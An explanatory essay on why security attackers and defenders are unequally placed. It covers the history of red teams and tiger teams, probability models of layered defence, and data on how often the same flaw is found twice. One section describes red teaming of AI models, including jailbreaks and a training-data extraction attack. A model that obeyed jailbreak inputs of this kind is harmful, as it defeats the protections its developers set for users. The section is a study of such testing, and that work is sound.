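# Red team and blue team asymmetry in security: why defenders must anticipate attacks they have not yet seen

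## Red teams, blue teams and the basic terms

In computer security, a red team is a group of people, or sometimes a program, that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. A blue team builds, defends and repairs the system. Security writers often call the contest between attackers and defenders asymmetric, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must close them all, including the ones nobody has found yet. For example, a burglar trying to enter an office building with forty doors needs only one to be unlocked, and can spend all week looking for it. The guard has to secure all forty every night, as well as an old loading hatch that isn't on any floor plan.

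### An exercise from start to finish

Before an ordinary exercise begins, the red team and the organisation that hired it agree on rules of engagement, a document that sets out which systems the testers may touch, what sort of attacker they are to imitate, who receives the findings and when, and what legal protection the testers have. A few managers, whom practitioners call the white team, know about the exercise and referee it. The testers need legal protection because most of what they do would be a crime without permission. In Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, Rich Marshall, who helped design a 1997 US military exercise called Eligible Receiver, recalls having to persuade government lawyers, and eventually the Attorney General, that the exercise would break no law and would not bring down the Internet.

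The red team then gathers what it can about the target from outside, including from job advertisements that mention which software the company runs. It looks for a weak point, uses it to gain a foothold, and works from there towards an agreed goal, such as copying the payroll database. The blue team usually gets no warning. Its members watch logs and alerts as they do on any other day, and when something looks wrong, they treat it as a real intrusion by tracing the foothold, cutting it off and searching for others.

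After the exercise, the two sides meet to discuss it. Howard (2020), who once commanded the US Army's computer emergency response team, describes this in *First principles* as one of the main benefits of the exercise. He points out that defenders can ask a red team how it responded to each countermeasure, which no real intruder will explain. A written report follows. The red team demonstrates each weakness and argues for how serious it is, and the host works out the repairs with the team's help. In a thorough exercise, the red team then repeats its attacks so that the defenders can check the repairs and tune their alarms. People call this joint work purple teaming.

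Practitioners disagree somewhat about where a red team ends and a penetration test begins. In Howard's usage, penetration testers look for any flaw by any route, while a red team imitates a known adversary, using only that adversary's methods. In his example from 2003, the Army found intruders, whom he identifies as the Chinese government, all over its networks. The defenders drew up a plan, built a copy of the military's unclassified network on a test range in San Antonio, and told their own red team to break in using the intruders' techniques. The red team failed, and the Army's leaders approved the plan. The test was good evidence that the plan worked against those techniques, but much weaker evidence about anything the intruders might try next.

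Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes a method he devised for penetration testing in the broader sense, the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology. Testers first list flaws the system might have, drawing on past experience and unclear parts of the design. They confirm or reject each one, mostly on paper and sometimes by a live attempt. They then consider whether each confirmed flaw points to others of the same kind, and finally help to remove the flaws they found. Ordinary testing checks that the advertised controls work, but these testers look for things the system can do that no specification mentions, so they have to come up with their own specification to test against.

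Even a small number of flaws found this way can be alarming. In the mid-1980s a US government team evaluated Multics, an operating system whose designers had made security an explicit goal since the 1960s. *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history edited by Van Vleck, includes one member's recollection that the team examined about a hundred hypothetical flaws and confirmed five critical ones, along with a dozen or so minor bugs. The same member does not remember the team deliberately testing the fixes afterwards, because most of them looked so simple.

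### From war games to tiger teams

The colours have two reported origins. Howard, relying on the writer Peter Attia, traces them to *Kriegsspiel*, the tabletop game used to train Prussian army officers in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces represented the Prussians, most of whom wore blue, and red pieces the enemy. The other account traces the colours to the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red represented the Soviet Union and blue the United States. Both accounts may be true, since American planners could have inherited the older convention, but the term "red team" seems to date from the American exercises.

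Many of those early teams never broke into anything. As Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara had a red team and a blue team examine which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. In 1982 President Reagan ordered the creation of a permanent red team to study how the Soviets might get around arms control agreements. At Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert, a standing Army opposing force used Soviet tactics against visiting units in mock battles. Howard went there in 1986 with an artillery battalion, which lost for two weeks without serious consequences.

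Computer security came to the same practice in a different way. Early computers ran one user's job at a time. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s kept many people's programs and data in memory at once, and let them work from distant terminals where no operator could see them. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the clear recognition of the problem to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computing conference that a secure system must treat every user's program as hostile. By then RAND, working for the government, had already tried to get past the controls of some early time-sharing systems.

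The people who did this work in the following years were called tiger teams. By 1964, aerospace engineers were using the term for specialists picked to find every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. In computing, it came to mean a group that tests a system's protection by trying to defeat it.

The test of DIAOLS shows what such teams could do. DIAOLS was a computer system that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had run since 1969, at first under another name. It protected information with encryption and checked users' access rights. The agency hoped to use it for multilevel security, which means keeping material of several classification levels on one machine and letting each user see only what their clearance allows. DIA staff had tested the system extensively, but this did not prepare the agency for the test teams from across the intelligence community that it let in from July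 1971 to August 1972. An NSA history that Van Vleck quotes calls the result "a disaster" for the agency and says the testers had penetrated the operating system so thoroughly that they controlled it from a distant terminal. There was talk of further tests, but DIAOLS never won certification for multilevel use.

Multics was a harder target than DIAOLS, which ran on a commercial operating system, but its security also failed. Between about 1972 and 1974, a tiger team from the Air Force and MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, attacked the copy of Multics at MIT. Tom Van Vleck, who had written the code that stored its passwords, recounts in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting. A panel led by the consultant James Anderson had already told the Air Force in October 1972 that tiger teams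 had succeeded whenever they tried.

These programmes also trained attackers. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, credits the US Defense Department with driving the development of sophisticated penetration methods, and describes how American agencies later used them in offensive operations. By the 1990s, the military term "red team" was established in network security. An NSA red team carried out Eligible Receiver in 1997 and, according to Security Magazine, got into the whole defence establishment's network in four days. The exercise also found foreign spies already in the network.

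### Vulnerability, exploit, patch and the rest

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of that flaw. In the office building, the unlocked hatch is the vulnerability, and the exploit is a way of reaching it with a ladder while the guard is on the other side. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone works out an exploit for it.

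A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the machines that have it. The Multics evaluators of the 1980s noticed that even fixes marked as critical took some time to reach the computers they were testing on. Until a fix arrived, anyone who knew of the flaw could still exploit it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. The term can also mean an attack that exploits such a flaw. The name refers to the defender having had zero days to prepare.

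A threat model is a statement of what the defender assumes an attacker wants, knows and can do. It determines what counts as a failure. One of the first papers on Multics, from 1965, states that "Multics does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage", and its designers did not intend it to. A few years later the Air Force wanted a computer that could hold secrets of several levels at once, and considered Multics for the job. Its threat model now included the opponents that the 1965 paper had excluded. A defence can become inadequate when the threat model changes, even if the code stays the same.

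The attack surface is every point at which an attacker can try something. For the building, it includes the doors and the hatch, but also the letterbox and the receptionist. For a computer system, it is wider than newcomers tend to expect. Weissman's list of places where penetration testers find flaws includes software, hardware, documentation, how people operate the system, and how the manufacturer ships it.

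### Red teaming an AI model

In the 2020s AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" for adversarial testing of their models. The testers seldom need to break into a system, because they can talk to the model as any user can. They write inputs, or have another program write them, and look for cases where the model does something its developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was supposed to refuse.

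People disagree about how far AI red teaming is the same activity as network red teaming. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a specialised branch of the older discipline and that its practitioners would do better to acknowledge this. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on network red teams. Every paper in the AI group described an attack on an AI component, and no paper in the network group did. None of the AI papers reported the opening stages of a network exercise, such as agreeing terms with the host or scanning the target. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two communities had little contact.

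The most important difference is what happens after a flaw is reported. A network vulnerability often comes from an isolated mistake, such as a wrongly configured access control, and a small change to the code removes it. A model's bad answer can seldom be traced to a single mistake. Its behaviour comes from training, its developers often cannot tell why a given failure occurred, and there may be no line of code to correct. Sinha and colleagues give the example of adversarial images, pictures altered so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers have worked on for more than a decade with little progress towards a general fix. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, later repairs do not reach the copies people already have.

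Some weaknesses in AI models can be patched, however. Researchers who found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models reported it, and OpenAI patched it, though Google later released models with the same weakness. Network security has also long had flaws that nobody can remove. Spectre is a family of flaws in the design of modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the Internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Defenders patch the exploits they know of, make attacks harder, and rely on defence in depth, which means arranging several layers of protection so that an attacker must pass all of them. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt this approach. Testers would report an unpatchable weakness as a class and record each working attack as one instance of it, so that nobody assumes that blocking one jailbreak prevents all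 others.

Other researchers would keep the two fields apart, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them, because rules made for software may not fit AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that an attacker does not care whether the easiest way in is through the model or the ordinary software around it. That seems right for theft and sabotage, but less obviously so for some of the harms AI testers look for, such as a chatbot's effect on a user's mental health, which may involve no intruder. For such harms, Sinha and colleagues themselves advise network teams to call in psychologists.

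### Several asymmetries under one slogan

Weissman's handbook already has the slogan in nearly its modern form. It says that repairing flaws as they turn up is a losing method, because the hacker needs to find only one and the vendor has to fix them all. People use that slogan to make at least five different claims.

The plainest asymmetry is coverage, since an attacker can concentrate on one point while a defender has to spread effort over the whole attack surface. Unknown flaws are a different problem, because even a defender with unlimited staff can't fix a flaw that nobody has found. The defender also usually has to build first, so the attacker can study the result before choosing what to do. Evidence is uneven as well, because a single successful break-in proves that a system is insecure, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it is safe. The last asymmetry is between the resources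 needed to mount an attack and those needed to prevent one. According to Van Vleck, one lesson of Multics is that attackers will put in far more time than simple economic models would justify, which suggests that making attacks harder may deter fewer attackers than a defender would hope.

These asymmetries do not always occur together. A vault with a single door has no coverage problem, but a burglar can still study its lock for a month before touching it.

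## The argument that one way in is enough

The coverage argument starts from the premise that a system fails if any one of its parts fails. The attacker chooses which part to attack, and the defender cannot know that choice beforehand, so the defender must protect every part.

The burglar can get into the office building if a single door is unlocked, so the guard has to keep all forty doors and the hatch locked at once. "There is a way in" and "there is no way in" are negations of each other, so logic alone favours neither side. If every entrance really is locked, the burglar can search forever without getting in. The attacker has the advantage because there are many places where something can go wrong.

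Suppose a system has 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a hole that an attacker could use. The chance that all 100 parts are sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one hole is about 63%.

Securing only some of the parts lowers the risk less than one might hope. If the defender makes fifty of the 100 parts perfect and leaves the rest alone, the chance of a hole somewhere is still 39%. To bring it down to 5% while keeping all 100 parts, the defender would have to make each part about twenty times less likely to have a hole. Removing parts can be easier, and cutting the system to 20 parts lowers the chance to 18%.

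The 63% figure depends on the hundred parts having flaws independently of one another. If they are all doors with the same make of lock, and there is a 1% chance that the make is defective, the chance of a hole is only 1%, but a defect would let an attacker open every door. The 63% is also only the chance that a hole exists, and an attacker still has to find it.

### The textbook version

The 2002 edition of *Writing Secure Code*, a manual for programmers by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, gives the textbook form of this argument. A section of the opening chapter, "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", sets out four principles. The first is the argument itself: "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." Another concerns unknown vulnerabilities, which are a separate problem.

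The remaining two concern time and conduct. Howard and LeBlanc write that the defender must be constantly vigilant while the attacker can strike at will. This multiplies the coverage problem, since locking forty doors every night for a year gives a guard 14,600 chances to forget one. A guard who forgets a given door only one night in 10,000 still has about a 77% chance of leaving at least one open during the year, and a burglar who comes back every night will find it. They also write that the defender must play by the rules while the attacker can play dirty. For example, a criminal may bribe the receptionist, while a hired red team keeps to its rules of engagement.

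The IEEE reviewer of *Writing Secure Code* thought these four principles were poor choices and complained that the book lacked a basis for design. The same complaint applies to the idea of defending "all points", because a defender without a written threat model can't say which points count, and so can never finish defending them.

### Tao's duality

In three short posts, the mathematician Terence Tao (2025) called red and blue teams dual, a mathematical term for pairs that mirror each other. The blue team needs every part of a system to hold, while the red team needs at least one part to fail.

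Contributions to the two teams therefore combine differently. Tao observes, in passages excerpted by qsort in *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*, that a system made of a strong component and a weak one is insecure. A red team's findings, by contrast, often add to one another. A report that describes a serious vulnerability and a trivial one is more useful than one that describes only the serious one.

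Tao concludes that unreliable contributors may be more useful as critics than as builders. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten people each build one component, and each gets it right nine times in ten. The chance that the whole system is sound is 0.9^10, about 35%. Suppose ten much weaker people all look for the same flaw, each with a 30% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.7^10, about 97%. Tao adds that unreliable critics help only if they supplement reliable ones rather than replace them, and that a blue team can use unreliable builders if its red team is good enough to catch almost all their errors.

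Tao applied this to AI tools, which many people want to use on the blue side, for instance to write code. The discussion thread *Tao on “blue team” vs. “red team” LLMs* quotes him as saying that the tools' unreliability and opacity might make them better suited to criticising human experts' work. Opacity does less harm in a critic because an expert can check a reported flaw without knowing why the tool reported it, whereas a hidden flaw in something the tool has built may go unnoticed.

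Tao extended the distinction to other fields. In software, the blue team writes code and the red team tests it. In mathematics, he calls the two sides optimists and pessimists, and says the strongest collaborations he has seen had roughly equal numbers of each. One programmer in the thread found AI-written tests safe to add almost indiscriminately, because a wrong test is easy to remove. Another, who had worked on old codebases, replied that a wrong test does more damage than wrong code, because when it fails years later, nobody can tell whether the bug is in the program or the test. Adding a red team's findings is safe only as long as someone has the time and knowledge to discard the false ones.

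After a later talk with Tao, the mathematician Ann Dooms reported that he still preferred people to build and AI to criticise, by then mainly because of the loss of skill. People who let AI build for them must still be able to judge the result, and they may lose that ability if they never build anything themselves. This reason would hold even for a perfectly reliable tool, whereas the argument that AI is unreliable weakens as the tools improve.

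### Whether the attacker can strike anywhere

The claim that defenders cannot know where an attack will come from has some support from practice. *The Defender's Dilemma*, a RAND study by Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), notes that defenders rarely leave known holes unpatched for long. A successful hacker has therefore often found a path that nobody was watching. The 18 chief information security officers interviewed for the study felt that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. This is the impression of a small group, but its members see attacks regularly.

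It is less clear that attackers can strike wherever they like. Libicki and colleagues point out that hackers weigh the effort of breaking in against their expected gain, which is generally much less than the victim's loss. A system can therefore be vulnerable and still not be worth attacking. This does little to protect an organisation from a foreign intelligence service determined to get in. Libicki and colleagues say such an organisation needs a nearly impenetrable system.

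In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags model the same idea as a game between attackers and defenders. An attacker gains from each successful attack but risks a fine. With one attacker and one defender, the attacker stays away from even an unprotected target if the expected fine is larger than the most the attacker could gain. They acknowledge that the threat is weak in many real cases, because home users and small organisations can seldom afford to identify an attacker or persuade the police to act.

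Attackers also have to choose with incomplete information. Zeltser, in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender’s Advantage*, argues that defenders can know their own network better than any intruder and can arrange it to suit themselves. His example is single sign-on, which sends every login through one service. Defenders can put their best checks there, and attackers have to get past them. However, anyone who defeats the sign-on service may gain access to everything behind it. Single sign-on makes sense when one well-protected login is safer than many ordinary ones, which is probably often the case because each separate login gives attackers another chance to break in.

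The weakest-link argument does not imply that a defender should protect everything. Libicki and colleagues say that an organisation should minimise the sum of its security spending and its expected losses from attacks. Past some point, closing another hole costs more than it saves. They admit that this point is hard to find, because an organisation knows what it has spent but can only guess at the attacks it has prevented.

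Weak links can make protection a bad investment. Fultz and Grossklags consider a network where each member decides how much to spend on protection, but the least protected member determines how well everyone is protected. Members can instead insure themselves, for example by keeping backups that reduce the damage. If a successful attack costs a member 100, full protection costs 20 and full insurance costs 40, their formula makes protection the better choice only when every member reaches at least 75% of full protection. Below that level, a member would do better to let the attack succeed and restore from backups.

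### The intruder's dilemma

After getting in, many intruders still have a good deal to do, such as finding the payroll database, gaining permission to read it and copying it out. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued that the slogan is reversed at this stage, because a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder's presence to start responding. Even a single compromised machine may show several such signs, and an intruder who spreads to other machines creates more. Bejtlich remarks that, perversely, a bigger intrusion is more likely to attract attention.

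He presented this as a companion to the defender's dilemma, not a refutation of it. He accepted that in most networks a foothold on one machine soon leads to control of others. He also thought that detection depends on how much the defenders can see, which they often can't control because other departments own the computers.

In his talk *Five Lies & a Truth*, Bianco (2022), a security strategist at the software company Splunk, called the defender's dilemma actively harmful because it demoralises defenders and leads them to waste resources. He argued that it describes only the initial entry, while an attacker has to avoid detection at every phase of the attack.

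He also responded to Howard and LeBlanc's other points. He conceded that the need for constant vigilance is "kind of true", but said that automation can do much of the watching and that defenders can use the time between attacks to improve. He rejected the idea that defenders must play by the rules, saying "there's no such thing as cheating for the Blue Team". Defenders are free to deceive intruders with decoys. For example, they can plant a file named "salaries" that no employee has any reason to open, and detect anyone who opens it.

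The odds favor the defender when an intruder has to complete several steps undetected. Suppose there are six steps, and the defender has an independent 30% chance of detecting each one. The intruder completes all six undetected with probability 0.7^6, or about 12%, so the defender has about an 88% chance of detecting the intrusion. The 100-part system has a 63% chance of containing a hole. If an attacker is sure to find any hole there is, and then has to complete the six steps, the chance of an undetected success is 63% of 12%, or roughly 7%.

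The 30% is only an illustration, and the result is less reassuring at lower rates. At 10% per step, the chance of detection falls to 47%. The rate also changes over time. Libicki and colleagues describe a contest in which defenders buy tools to spot hackers inside their networks and hackers develop techniques to evade those tools.

The six chances to detect an intruder may also not be independent. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password can make every step look like an administrator's ordinary work. If all six checks have the same blind spot, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of detection is 30% instead of 88%. Correlation between doors therefore helps the defender, because it lowers the chance that at least one of a hundred is open, but correlation between checks hurts the defender, because it lowers the chance that at least one of the six detects the intruder.

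An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. Bejtlich claimed only that one sign is enough to start a response, which may not stop the intruder. If the staff follow up only half of the detections in time, the effective detection rate falls to 15% per step, and the chance of catching the intruder drops from 88% to 62%.

Even a prompt response can come after the damage. One commenter in *Tao on “blue team” vs. “red team” LLMs* described a lawsuit in which a company alleged that attackers had phoned its outsourced help desk, asked for credentials, and then got the help desk to reset the second login check on a security employee's account. The company said it detected them and cut off their access within three hours. That was a success by the standard of Bejtlich's dilemma, but three hours may be long enough to copy a great deal. The Army's discovery in 2003 of intruders all over its networks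 fits his remark about big intrusions, but it also shows how far an intrusion can spread before anybody notices.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 12% chance of going unnoticed, ten independent attempts have about a 72% chance of producing at least one undetected success. In practice the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because defenders learn from the ones they catch. Bianco emphasizes that when defenders quickly detect and block something the attacker relies on, the attacker has to spend effort replacing it.

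### Doors side by side and doors in a row

Whether a system is only as strong as its weakest part depends on how its parts are arranged. A burglar facing forty outside doors needs to open only one, but must open all three locked doors in a corridor to reach the payroll office at the end. Another commenter in the thread made this point against Tao, noting that a corridor of strong and weak doors is as strong as its strongest door. Defence in depth is an attempt to make attackers get through several defences in sequence.

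Fultz and Grossklags define the difference mathematically. Each member of a group contributes a level of protection between 0 and 1, and a rule combines those levels into one for the group. In a weakest-link system, the rule takes the minimum. For example, one weak password on a private network can expose everyone on it. In a best-shot system, the rule takes the maximum, as when a censor fails to suppress a document because one copy survives. In a total-effort system, it takes the average, as when an attacker tries to slow down a file transfer shared among many computers. If nine members protect themselves to a level of 0.9 and one to 0.2, the group's level is 0.2 under the minimum, 0.9 under the maximum and 0.83 under the average. Fultz and Grossklags also model loosely coupled networks, where an attack harms only the least protected members.

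Most organisations' networks combine the two arrangements. Libicki and colleagues divide many attacks into two stages. Attackers first penetrate an ordinary user's computer, then use it to move through the network towards their target. Any employee's computer will do for the first stage, so the computers stand side by side. The barriers between the penetrated computer and the target form a row, though each barrier may have several weak points side by side.

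A second layer therefore helps more the fewer parts it has. The 100-part system has a 63% chance of a hole. If a second, independent layer behind it also has 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of a hole, the chance of a path through both layers is about 40%. If the second layer has only five such parts, the chance is about 3%.

*Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense* (Atkinson and Kress, 2023) models a network with an outer layer of defense that faces the Internet and an inner one that protects sensitive files. Between them sit machines, such as the mail server, that have to communicate with the outside. At each layer, the attacker races to break through before the defender detects the attack. If the attacker works at rate *r* and the defender at rate *d*, the attacker wins with probability *r*/(*r* + *d*). The attacker has to win both races, so the defender needs to win only one.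 When the sides are equally capable and both divide their resources evenly between the layers, the attacker wins each race half the time and both a quarter of the time.

This model reverses Howard and LeBlanc's first principle. The attacker must put some effort into both layers, since neglecting either means certain failure, while the defender can choose the stronger point. If the attacker's edge is much greater at the outer layer, the defender may do best to abandon that layer and put everything into the inner one.

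Two layers help less when the same skills defeat both. Suppose the two sides are equally capable, but the attacker can use all its resources at each layer in turn while the defender has to split its own. By Atkinson and Kress's formula, the attacker wins each race two times in three, and both races 44% of the time. If only the defender can reuse its resources, the attacker wins both 11% of the time. Two layers also don't save a badly outmatched defender. An attacker three times as effective at both layers wins 56% of the time, even when both sides have to split their resources.

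The model also allows for an attacker who gets through the outer layer, finds something worth having on the mail server, and stops there. If getting through the outer layer has a 50% chance of giving the attacker everything it wants, and both sides still divide their resources evenly, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 25% to 37.5%.

Atkinson and Kress had no data on how effective real attackers and defenders are, because such data is usually classified. They worked out what follows from the arrangement of the layers, assuming that a defender who detects an attack also defeats it. Where defenders do not respond to alarms, their real odds will be worse.

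A system can be only as secure as its weakest part against one attacker (weakest link) and as secure as its strongest part against another (best shot). Suppose a company keeps ten copies of a secret document on ten separate computers, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each. A spy needs only one copy and has nearly a 10% chance of getting one. A saboteur who wants to destroy the document has to break into all ten computers, which is practically impossible. But if one administrator's password opens all ten, the saboteur needs only that password.

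## Flaws and attacks that nobody has reported yet

Howard and LeBlanc's second principle, as O'Reilly lists it, is that "The defender can defend only against known attacks", while the attacker can probe for unknown vulnerabilities. How true this is depends on what the defender doesn't know, since an attack can be new in at least three ways.

An unreported attack may be a new instance of a known kind, such as a malicious program repackaged so that its file looks different. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, tracked 18 vulnerabilities, mostly in Windows and the programs that run on it, before and after their public disclosure. After disclosure, the number of distinct malicious files exploiting them rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. A filter that recognised only the first file would have missed almost all the others, but patching the vulnerability would have stopped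 them all.

An attack may use a new flaw of a known kind. In 2015, researchers disclosed that flaws in Stagefright, a part of Android that handles media files, let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. Herr, Schneier and Morris note in *Taking Stock* (2017) that the patch for the original bug left many related ones unfixed. People knew by then what kind of mistake to look for and roughly where, but someone still had to find each remaining flaw.

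An attack of a new kind is harder to prepare for, because it uses a route that defenders haven't thought to guard. The Spectre flaws were of this kind when researchers published them in 2018. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early, and few programmers had realized that attackers could exploit this.

The boundaries between kinds of attack depend on how broadly the defender defines each kind. A guard who searches everything that comes through the wall would open a crate with something hidden inside, even without having heard of that trick.

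### Known attacks and the design basis

Fred Cohen, who wrote the 2003 IEEE review of *Writing Secure Code*, called the second principle "an excellent example of why you need a design basis". In engineering, a design basis is the set of conditions a structure must withstand, such as the highest flood a dam must hold back. Engineers calculate from those conditions, so they don't need a list of past failures.

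Cohen doesn't define the term in his review, but one of his complaints shows what he means. The book he reviews gives separate chapters to memory overruns, malicious database queries and malicious web input. Cohen considers these largely one problem, because in each case the program lets outside data act as instructions. A program designed to keep data and instructions separate resists the whole group, including attacks of this kind that nobody has discovered.

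The second principle is therefore false if taken literally. A good lock keeps out burglars the guard has never heard of, and a guard who admits only people on the staff list doesn't have to recognise burglars. Howard and LeBlanc can't have meant it literally, because in their own third chapter they advise programmers to minimise the attack surface, give each program the least privilege it needs and plan on failure, all of which helps against attacks that nobody has described. The principle is more accurate for patches, because defenders can write them only for flaws that someone has found.

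Cohen's answer has limits too. A design basis consists of assumptions, and an attack can fall outside them. Spectre can leak secrets from a program that contains no programming error, because its programmers assumed that the processor's guesses about which instructions to run next would not expose data. Programmers also make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code.

### Paddy and Brian

How many of those mistakes can a defender hope to find before an attacker does? Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, answered with a short calculation. (He was a computer scientist at Cambridge, and not the James Anderson whose panel advised the US Air Force.)

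Suppose that a large program such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to stop him by finding each bug before he does. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs, the commercial evaluation laboratories and help from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

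In a year, Paddy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular bug. There are a million bugs, so he can expect to find one. Brian's chance of finding any particular bug is 10^7/10^9, or 1%, so he finds about 10,000 of them. The chance that these include the bug Paddy finds is also 1%.

Anderson's paper gives figures of 100,000 bugs found by Brian and a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them, but these would require ten times as much testing as Brian does in the paper. The error overstates Brian's chances, so correcting it strengthens the conclusion. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing the bug Paddy found.

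More time doesn't help Brian much. The chance that *T* hours of testing uncover a given bug is 1 − e^(−*T*/10^9), or about 9.5% after ten years of Brian's work. By then Paddy has found about ten bugs and needs only one that Brian has missed. At the printed rate, which is ten times faster, Brian would have had a 63% chance of finding any given bug, but only about a 1% chance of finding all ten. At his actual rate, he would need about 300 years to be 95% sure of finding a given bug.

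Anderson's figure of a million bugs in a program of 35 million lines, or about 29 per 1,000 lines, may be too high. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines, and far fewer after a thorough review. At 3 per 1,000, the program would have 105,000 bugs, and Paddy would need almost ten years to find his first. Brian's chance of having found the same bug by then would still be below 10%, so having fewer bugs slows Paddy down without making Brian more likely to find it first.

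Anderson considers three ways the defender might escape this disadvantage. One is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy, the attacker, would then need about 100 volunteers to find one usable bug a year or, more realistically, would have to trade information with other people who want to break in. Together they would spend 100,000 hours looking for bugs. Brian, the defender, would spend 10 million hours, 100 times as many, and still find only 1% of the dangerous bugs.

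A single fix might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them all, including those neither man has found.

The defender's last option is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find its bugs. Suppose Brian's colleagues shrink it to a thousandth of its size, leaving 10 dangerous bugs instead of 10,000, and that with less code to search, each hour of testing is a thousand times as likely to find any given bug. The mean time to find each bug then drops to a million hours. Brian puts in ten million hours of testing a year, so he has a better than 99.9% chance of finding all ten bugs in the first year. Paddy, working alone, would take a hundred years on average to find one. Anderson thought that vendors were unlikely to do this soon, because a small trusted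 core makes applications harder to write, and developers leave platforms that annoy them for rival ones.

Some evidence suggests that sustained work on a carefully maintained system can reduce its vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found a decline in vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system, after years of audits, and another that found no clear sign of vulnerabilities running out in mature software. The paper treats the question as open.

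### How often two people find the same flaw

Anderson's argument depends on his remark that "different testers find different bugs". In his model, every bug is equally hard to find, and Paddy, the attacker, and Brian, the defender, search independently. Real bugs vary greatly in how hard they are to find, and Paddy will tend to find the easy ones, which Brian is also likely to find.

Even a few easy bugs make it more likely that Brian has already found Paddy's bug. If one bug in a thousand is a hundred times easier to find than the rest, about 9% of Paddy's finds will be easy ones, and Brian will have found 63% of the easy bugs within a year. The chance that he has found Paddy's bug then rises from 1% to about 7%. This variation in difficulty also makes Brian's later work less productive. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) describes a result, related to Anderson's,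 that testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group that finds vulnerabilities and builds exploits for them. They measured the share of the underlying flaws that other people had also found and made public. The median share was 0.87% over 90-day intervals and 5.76% over one-year intervals. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, the share was 40%.

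Herr and colleagues got higher numbers from a different source, more than 2,600 vulnerability records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery whenever two different parties reported the same flaw before the public learned of it.

| Software | Share of flaws that a second party also reported |
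|---|---|
| Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| OpenSSL | about 3.4% (2 of 57) |
| All four | 12.7% |

These figures are revised from the paper's first version, which gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because Google's testing system had filed some of the Chrome duplicates automatically. The OpenSSL figure rests on just two cases, but one of the best-known rediscoveries was in OpenSSL. Heartbleed, a flaw that could expose a website's private keys, went unnoticed for years until Google and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

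The two studies probably disagree because they looked at different flaws. Every flaw in Herr and colleagues' data had already been reported to the vendor, often by bug hunters competing for the same rewards, so these were flaws that bug hunters could find. The RAND data covered flaws that skilled professionals had kept secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. For example, fuzzing, or feeding a program large amounts of junk input until it crashes, tends to find different bugs than reading the code by hand.

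Defenders want to know how often different parties find the same flaw, and neither study fully measures this. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND data set is small and perhaps unusual, and that it records how often secret flaws became public. A rival intelligence service that finds the same flaw also keeps it secret, so the data don't include those rediscoveries.

Still, every measured rate except the 14-year one leaves Paddy in a strong position. If he holds three secret flaws, and each has an independent 21.9% chance of becoming public within the year (the highest rate in the table), he has only about a 1% chance of losing all three in that year.

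The rates may already be out of date, because many people now search for flaws with the same AI tools. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the fixes were still secret. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had more than one reporter. The Linux kernel's reporting rules, *security bugs*, now require anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers so often find the same bug on the same day.

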